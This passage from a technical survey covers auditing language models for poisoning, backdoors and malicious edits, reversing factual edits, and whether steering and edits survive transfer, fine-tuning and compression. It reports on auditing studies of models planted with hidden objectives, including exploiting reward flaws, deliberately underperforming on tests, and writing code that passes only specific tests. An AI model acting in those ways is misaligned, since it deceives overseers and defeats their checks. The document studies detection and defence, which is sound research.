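These tests were also easier than checking a single downloaded file. Astra always had a clean model to compare with and could rely on exactly one of the two candidates being bad. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find, and Goworek and colleagues didn't measure how often Astra would flag a harmless model.

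### Comparing the results with coin flips

Someone who chose between two models by flipping a coin would sometimes do well. The chance of getting at least $k$ right out of $n$ is

$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

For 7 out of 10, the sum counts the ways to get 7, 8, 9 or 10 right, which is 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of the 1,024 possible sequences.

| Test | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
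|---|---|---|
| Poisoned during training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17.2% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1.0% |
| Backdoored adapter, high effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Backdoored adapter, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about once in every six attempts, so a score of 7 is weak evidence that Astra could detect the later poisoning. Guessing would get at least 23 out of 32 right only about once in 100 attempts, even though that success rate is only slightly higher (72% compared with 70%).

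The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which isn't quite true. The 32 runs used two harmless and two malicious adapters, which make only four possible pairs. If Astra always gave the same answer for the same pair, there would be only four independent results, and random guessing would get all four right one time in 16. The real number of independent results is probably between four and 32. Similarly, the score of 10 out of 10 shows that Astra could reliably pick out this poisoned model, but not how often it would recognise others.

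### Finding and reversing edited facts

Edited facts may be easier to detect than backdoors because common editing methods leave distinctive patterns in the model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained simple classifiers to recognise edited facts from a model's activations and output probabilities. This worked well for several editing methods, but the auditor needs a list of facts to check. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of model editing, reports that edits made with MALMEN were still hard to detect, especially when the test facts came from a different source than the training facts.

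In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the inserted answer from the edited matrix without a list of facts. They fed the model five meaningless tokens and trained other weights in the edited layer so that the model would output the answer inserted in the matrix. After training on 600 edited matrices, the method identified the inserted answer for 99.4% of unseen ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 96.5% in Llama 3 8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. It worked nearly as well on kinds of fact absent from the training set.

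Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the same overfitting that makes an edited model answer "Steve Jobs" to unrelated questions about Microsoft. The inserted answer is so prominent that even a meaningless input can produce it. But the 600 training examples were edits of the original model. An auditor who had only the suspect copy would have to make practice edits on that copy, which might work less well.

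They also found a way to undo an edit without knowing what it was. They removed the $k$ parts of the matrix with the largest singular values, because the edit is prominent and should lie mostly in those parts. Values of $k$ between 10 and 15 worked best. This table shows how often the model's next token was then the original answer and how often it was still the edited one.

| Model | Original answer | Edited answer |
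|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 27.4% |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest rank-one piece had almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Some edits survived the attempted reversal. For example, the Qwen model still output that Nissan made the BMW 5 Series.

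Removing the largest parts of a matrix could also damage the model. When Shihab and colleagues did this to several layers, as the previous section described, the models got much worse at reasoning. Youssef and colleagues changed only one matrix, and Llama 3 did as well as before on six tests of language and general knowledge. Those tests don't require long calculations, so anyone who uses this repair should check reasoning separately.

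The same operation can help show whether a matrix has been edited. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for ordinary Wikipedia passages. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.84 versus 1.36.

Removing every edit is a poor solution if some of them are useful corrections. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to remove only chosen edits. They keep all the large pieces but learn which entries in those pieces' vectors to shrink. They use a version of the model without the large pieces as a guide to the original answers. The auditor has to say which facts to restore.

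In one test, researchers made 100 ROME edits and then tried to reverse 50 of them. They compared their method with simply using AlphaEdit to change the facts back.

| Model and dataset | New method: reversed / others kept | AlphaEdit: reversed / others kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 96% / 74% | 85% / 85% |
| Llama 3 8B, CounterFact | 76% / 84% | 76% / 91% |
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 97% / 77% | 99% / 47% |
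| Llama 3 8B, ZsRE | 73% / 87% | 61% / 86% |

The new method clearly preserved other edits better in only one of these four cases, and AlphaEdit preserved more on CounterFact. Both methods worked less well on edits spread across several layers. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact, the new method restored 59% of the chosen facts and kept 55% of the others.

### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and investigators try to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier exercises with human teams. In one, by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. Goel and colleagues point out that the teams didn't have the original model for comparison. In the other exercise, talking to the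 models wasn't enough to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

Exercises with human participants are hard to repeat because participants can't forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and had been trained to be less likely to confess to it. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct.

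With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The most useful addition, which raised the success rate to 58.0%, was a tool that wrote many varied openings and had the model continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The tool requires control over the exact input, which anyone running a downloaded model has, but it doesn't use the model's activations.

Access to internals added much less. The agent tried five such tools, including steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. A vector meant to make the models more honest was especially unhelpful, reducing overall success to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating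 them.

The tools sometimes found important evidence. The agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, though two of the prompting tools succeeded 15 times. In another case, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent never worked out that the model was writing code that passed only specific tests.

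Access to internals helped far more than it did in AuditBench in the experiments by Minder and colleagues, whose auditors could perhaps do better because they could compare each model with its original. None of AuditBench's five tools made this comparison. Minder and colleagues' models, unlike AuditBench's, also hadn't been trained to resist confessing, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from having the original model.

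Teaching models to report on themselves has since worked better. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses an approach similar to Goel and colleagues', and its adapters gave the AuditBench agent a higher success rate than any other tool, although they were not trained on similar models. But Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that these adapters missed some of the seven behaviours tested and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven and reported false behaviours about half as often. However, it needs the data used for fine-tuning, so it suits developers checking their own models better than someone who has only the weights.

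## Do results carry over to other models and other copies of the same model?

Methods for finding and changing a behaviour often work on other models, but usually only after someone searches again for the right layer, parts and strength. The exact vector or edit rarely transfers between separately trained models, because the order of their neurons and the meaning of their coordinates are arbitrary. It is much more likely to work in another copy of the same model, though further training and heavy compression can erase its effect. An explanation of how a model does a task may hold for other models even when they use different parts to do it.

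### One method on many models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind, trying three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights each.

Two of the methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A model can usually pick up a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite, from a few examples. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts with ten examples, and it is added to the residual stream when the prompt has none. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the stream at that layer. Da Silva and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with each vector to its accuracy with five examples on 11 tasks. The table gives the share of model and task combinations in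 which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method, at the best layer | Half | 75% | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best of many settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are probably optimistic, since only the best layer was kept for each combination and each function-vector test had only 50 word pairs. The best layer and the number of heads needed varied widely between models and tasks. Earlier work had found that about ten heads were enough in GPT-J, but Mistral 7B needed 128 of its 1,024 heads before it could name countries' capitals, and it kept improving up to 512.

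The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Its developers had reported results only for the first Llama family. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, it raised accuracy in two of ten models, made no difference in five and lowered it in three. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the models' layer counts, attention types or other design choices that explained the failures. At present, the only way to know whether such a method works on a new model is to test it.

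The right steering strength also differs between models. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) reports that the average length of the residual stream at the steered layers was 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 403 in Gemma 2 9B. A steering vector of length 5 would be more than half as long as Llama's stream but only about 1% as long as Gemma's.

A rule for choosing layers can transfer to other models better than a fixed layer number. Shihab and colleagues applied one rule to each model's weights to choose the layers where they removed the largest singular directions. The rule selected layers 16 to 24 in Llama 3.1 8B and layers 20 to 31 in Qwen2.5-14B. The resulting damage to reasoning varied more between models and tests than chance would explain. A method can also transfer without being useful. For example, Astra found nothing in Gemma 3 270M that a small edit could fix.

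### Circuits during training and in larger models

A circuit found in a model may no longer describe it after further training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits, including the one for indirect objects, through training in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Individual heads sometimes changed roles, even late in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The circuits in larger models had more parts and were more stable.

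Later work suggests that some of the apparent changes come from the search itself. One common search method tests the heads within each layer in an arbitrary order. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) changed only that order and got substantially different circuits for the same model and task. The circuits found in two models can therefore differ simply because of the search order.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, 2026) compared circuits for the same task on common and rare words. The circuits had different connections, but most connections found with one group of words also worked with the others. In models with more than 70 million weights, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping activations between common and rare words also worked, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than overlapping connections.

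An explanation such as "find the repeated name and copy the other one" may apply to a new model and suggest what to look for. But someone who wants to edit that model has to know which of its heads carry out these steps, and so has to repeat the patching experiments on it.

### Models without attention

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* found that Mamba recalls facts in a similar pattern to a transformer, even though it processes text with a running state of fixed size instead of attention. Restoring activations in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name, and restoring those in later layers mattered most at the end of the prompt. Rank-one edits at particular places in the model inserted new facts. The comparison covered factual recall in one Mamba model and a transformer of similar size, so it doesn't show that circuits for other tasks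 would match.

### Editing a model with many experts

Most editing methods assume that one matrix stores a layer's facts. As *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) describes it, a mixture-of-experts layer is a collection of such stores, and the router combines them differently for each token. If expert $n$ has the matrix $W_n$, the key $k_n$ and the router weight $g_n$, the layer's output is

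$$v = \sum_n g_n W_n k_n$$

Suppose the router gives one expert a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and an edit changes only the first. The edit must change that expert's output by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times the change intended for the layer's output. If a reworded question lowers the expert's weight to 0.4, the edit produces about 57% of the intended change.

Editing every expert at once avoids relying on a single expert, but it takes a lot of computation. With 128 experts of 1,000 neurons each, an exact solution would involve a matrix with 128,000 rows and columns, or about 16 billion entries. Any edit can also change which experts later routers select.

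*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems by updating the experts one at a time and applying AlphaEdit's projection to each separately. The edited layer's output then barely changes on a set of sampled prompts, so the routers in later layers should select the same experts as before. The method did better on CounterFact and ZsRE than editing methods adapted from ordinary models. As with AlphaEdit, the protection covers only inputs that resemble the sampled prompts.

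### Editing weights that run more than once

Looped models reuse the same layers within a forward pass. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes two, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro runs all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn runs two opening layers once, then repeats a core of four layers (16 times in the paper's tests), then runs two closing layers once.

An edit to Ouro's layer 20 therefore acts four times, once on each pass. A rank-one edit adds its vector in proportion to how well the current key matches the edited one. If the match is 100% on the first pass and 30% on the second, the edit adds 1.3 times its vector over those two passes, instead of adding it once. The first pass also changes the stream that the second receives, which may alter the key on the second pass.

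The passes can perform quite different computations. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) shows that changing only the activations entering a block can make the same weights perform a different step. This control worked over one or two loops and weakened over more. The experiments didn't edit any weights, so they don't show how well factual edits work in looped models. In a model like Huginn, editing an opening or closing layer would at least ensure that the edit acts only once.

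### Mapping a direction from one model to another

Two models often have residual streams of different widths, so a steering vector from one may not even fit the other. The usual solution is to run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map between their activations:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant $b$ cancels and the mapped vector is $Mv$. For example, if model A uses two numbers and model B uses three, the map might be

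$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Early successes came from models in the same family. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used a vector from a 2-billion-weight Gemma model to make a 9-billion-weight one write about dogs. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used vectors from Gemma 2 2B to change the language of Gemma 2 9B's answers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted its map to the models' token vectors instead of their activations, and steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions.

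Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the harder case of transfer between model families. They fitted maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 neutral texts, then moved directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment from each model to each of the others, for 12 cases in total. Directions for detecting a concept kept 81% to 91% of the accuracy above chance that the receiving model's own direction achieved. Directions for steering kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and did worse than the detection directions in 11 of the 12 cases.

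The gap is less certain than it looks, because nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The detectors were also close to perfect, which makes small losses hard to see. On a scale that corrects for this, the detectors kept 65% to 79% of their performance, still more than steering in nine cases. Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

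### Does similar training produce similar structure?

Bello and colleagues argue that models trained on similar text should learn the same features, each in its own coordinates, because the text contains the same patterns of words. Successful mapping supports this, but a linear map is very flexible, with almost 17 million adjustable entries between two models that have 4,096 numbers per activation. A rotation is a stricter test because it can't stretch or squash anything to improve the fit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that the representations in language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. Its transfer test fits the rotation on one set of concepts and steers with others, using random directions and shuffled rotations as controls.

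Other results suggest that models differ in ways a shared set of features wouldn't predict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracted directions for ten traits, such as emotions, from Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Steering a model towards a trait improved its predictions of text written with that trait more reliably when the same model had written the text than when the other model had. Da Silva and colleagues also found failures in models with very similar designs.

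These findings are compatible if models mostly represent the same things but differ in how their later layers respond to them. A direction can then identify sentiment in several models but have a much weaker effect in some of them. The evidence supports using another model's direction as a starting point and measuring its effect in the new model before relying on it.

### Copies that someone has fine-tuned or merged

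A fine-tuned model normally keeps the original model's coordinates, so a user can add the same vector or weight change without any mapping. The vector or weight change may still work less well when moved between the two models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. A vector trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B raised that model's average score from 0.91 to 9.18. A vector trained on the instruction-tuned version raised the base model's score to only 3.24 in one set-up and 0.95 in another.

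Differences between whole checkpoints can transfer too. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) computed the difference in weights between a fine-tuned model and a version of it trained to tolerate compression. Adding this difference to a model fine-tuned for another task made that model substantially better at tolerating compression to three bits.

Merging an edited model with unedited ones weakens the edit. If the merged model takes a proportion $p$ of its weights from the edited copy, it contains $p\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$. An edit to the parent that contributed 36% of Monarch-7B would enter the merged model at 36% of its strength. That may be too little to change the most probable answer, particularly if the other parents' training has altered the subject's key.

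Further fine-tuning can remove an edit even if the new training data are unrelated to it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and training method. Here are the success rates for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE, before and after training on commonsense questions. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

| Model | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After training all weights |
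|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

MEMIT's edits often lasted better than AlphaEdit's. With 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA lowered MEMIT's success rate by about 10 percentage points and AlphaEdit's by 35. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it writes into directions that ordinary text barely uses, so training can overwrite the edits without affecting the loss. This is plausible for LoRA, which starts from random directions. It is a weaker explanation for the damage from training all the weights, because a plain gradient step hardly changes a matrix along directions absent from its inputs. Changes in earlier layers, which alter the keys, may matter more.

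When fine-tuning erases an edit, the original answer doesn't always return. In one case, an edit changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and fine-tuning then changed it to "London". Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to undo a malicious edit.

Cheng and colleagues also report that training only some layers of Llama 2 removes more edits than training all of them. This is doubtful because their all-layer figures, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to the DoRA results for GPT-2 XL in their main table. That table lists 61% and 56.9% for Llama 2, and with these figures, training only some layers no longer has an advantage.

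The editing method also matters in other experiments. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) removed every training example related to the edits and still found that some methods' edits were vulnerable to fine-tuning. It is safest to fine-tune first, edit afterwards and keep a record of the edits so they can be repeated.

### What rounding does to a small edit

Even saving a checkpoint can change an edit. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 1 and 2, bf16 values are 1/128 (about 0.0078) apart.

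Suppose a weight stored in bf16 is 1.5. Adding 0.003 gives 1.503, which rounds back to 1.5, so that part of the edit is lost. Adding 0.005 gives 1.505, which rounds up to about 1.5078, so the actual change is more than 50% larger than intended. The gaps between the values bf16 can store shrink roughly in proportion for smaller weights, so a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's value is always lost and one of more than about 0.4% always registers. Whether a change between those sizes registers depends on the weight.

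Rounding matters most for edits that spread a small change over millions of weights, as ROME's do. It also matters for edits made in many steps, since rounding after each step could discard every step's change. Koltcov and colleagues avoid this by adding the complete edit at 32-bit precision and rounding once.

Four-bit storage has only 16 levels. If a group of weights ranges from −0.15 to 0.15 and the levels are evenly spaced, they are

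$$\frac{0.30}{15} = 0.02$$

apart. With eight bits, the gap would be about 0.0012, which is 17 times smaller. A 4-bit weight of 0.03 that an edit raises to 0.038 goes straight back to 0.03. *CACHE-UK* (2026), which studies edits to compressed models in finance, treats any change smaller than a full gap as lost. With ordinary rounding the limit for a weight already on one of the levels is half a gap.

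Compressing after the edit is less predictable. A weight of 0.019 rounds to 0.01, but if an edit raises it to 0.021, it rounds to 0.03. Rounding turns this change of 0.002 into one of 0.02, but it erases the same change to most other weights. Someone who edits a single matrix can avoid this by storing that matrix at 16 bits and compressing the rest.

### Edits and steering in compressed models

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tested edits made with MEMIT, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning, in batches of 50. Compression weakened all of them, most steeply between four bits and two. Editing a model that was already compressed generally worked better than compressing an edited one. In the *CACHE-UK* experiments, existing editing methods changed almost every target answer in 4-bit models, but only 12% to 22% of reworded questions got the new answer.

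Some interventions still work on compressed models. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) makes a model forget chosen material by training gates that control parts of the model. Compressing the edited model to eight bits lowered its score on a test of forgetting only from 0.770 to 0.762. Applying the method directly to a 4-bit model gave a score of 0.751.

Steering has an advantage here because the vector can stay at 16 bits even when the weights have only four. Bhandari and Wade extracted vectors separately from full-precision and compressed copies of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model's vectors were nearly parallel across versions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.989 at eight bits and 0.945 at four. When steering shifted sentiment by the same amount, it lowered arithmetic accuracy about as much at eight bits as at full precision, but the 4-bit result was too uncertain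 to compare. In Mistral 7B, compression to four bits did far more harm than steering, by itself lowering accuracy on school-level word problems from 54.5% to 36.5%.

Bhandari and Wade didn't try the full-precision vectors on the compressed copies. Makarov did a similar test in *One Vector or Many?* (2026), using a method that adds a different vector depending on which group of activations a token resembles. On 4-bit models, steering fitted to the full-precision model reduced toxic text about as well as steering fitted to the compressed model, with no statistically significant difference. Makarov tested only two models, each with about 2 billion weights.

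### Few tests on large models

Most of the evidence about transfer comes from models with fewer than 15 billion weights. The circuit studies used much smaller models, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments on fine-tuning used models with up to 8 billion weights. Marasini and colleagues' WeightBench, which covers edits written by other language models, used models with up to 7 billion.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of what changes with model size. Language models edited weaker models so that the weaker ones could do a task without examples in the prompt. In a model with 7 billion weights, the six completed edits averaged 89.7% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for LoRA. That average leaves out attempts that the editors didn't finish. The edits also had to be larger than in smaller models, and the largest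 edits damaged other abilities.

Da Silva and colleagues' study is the main exception. In it, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion weights, but DoLa did not improve any of the three largest models on TruthfulQA.
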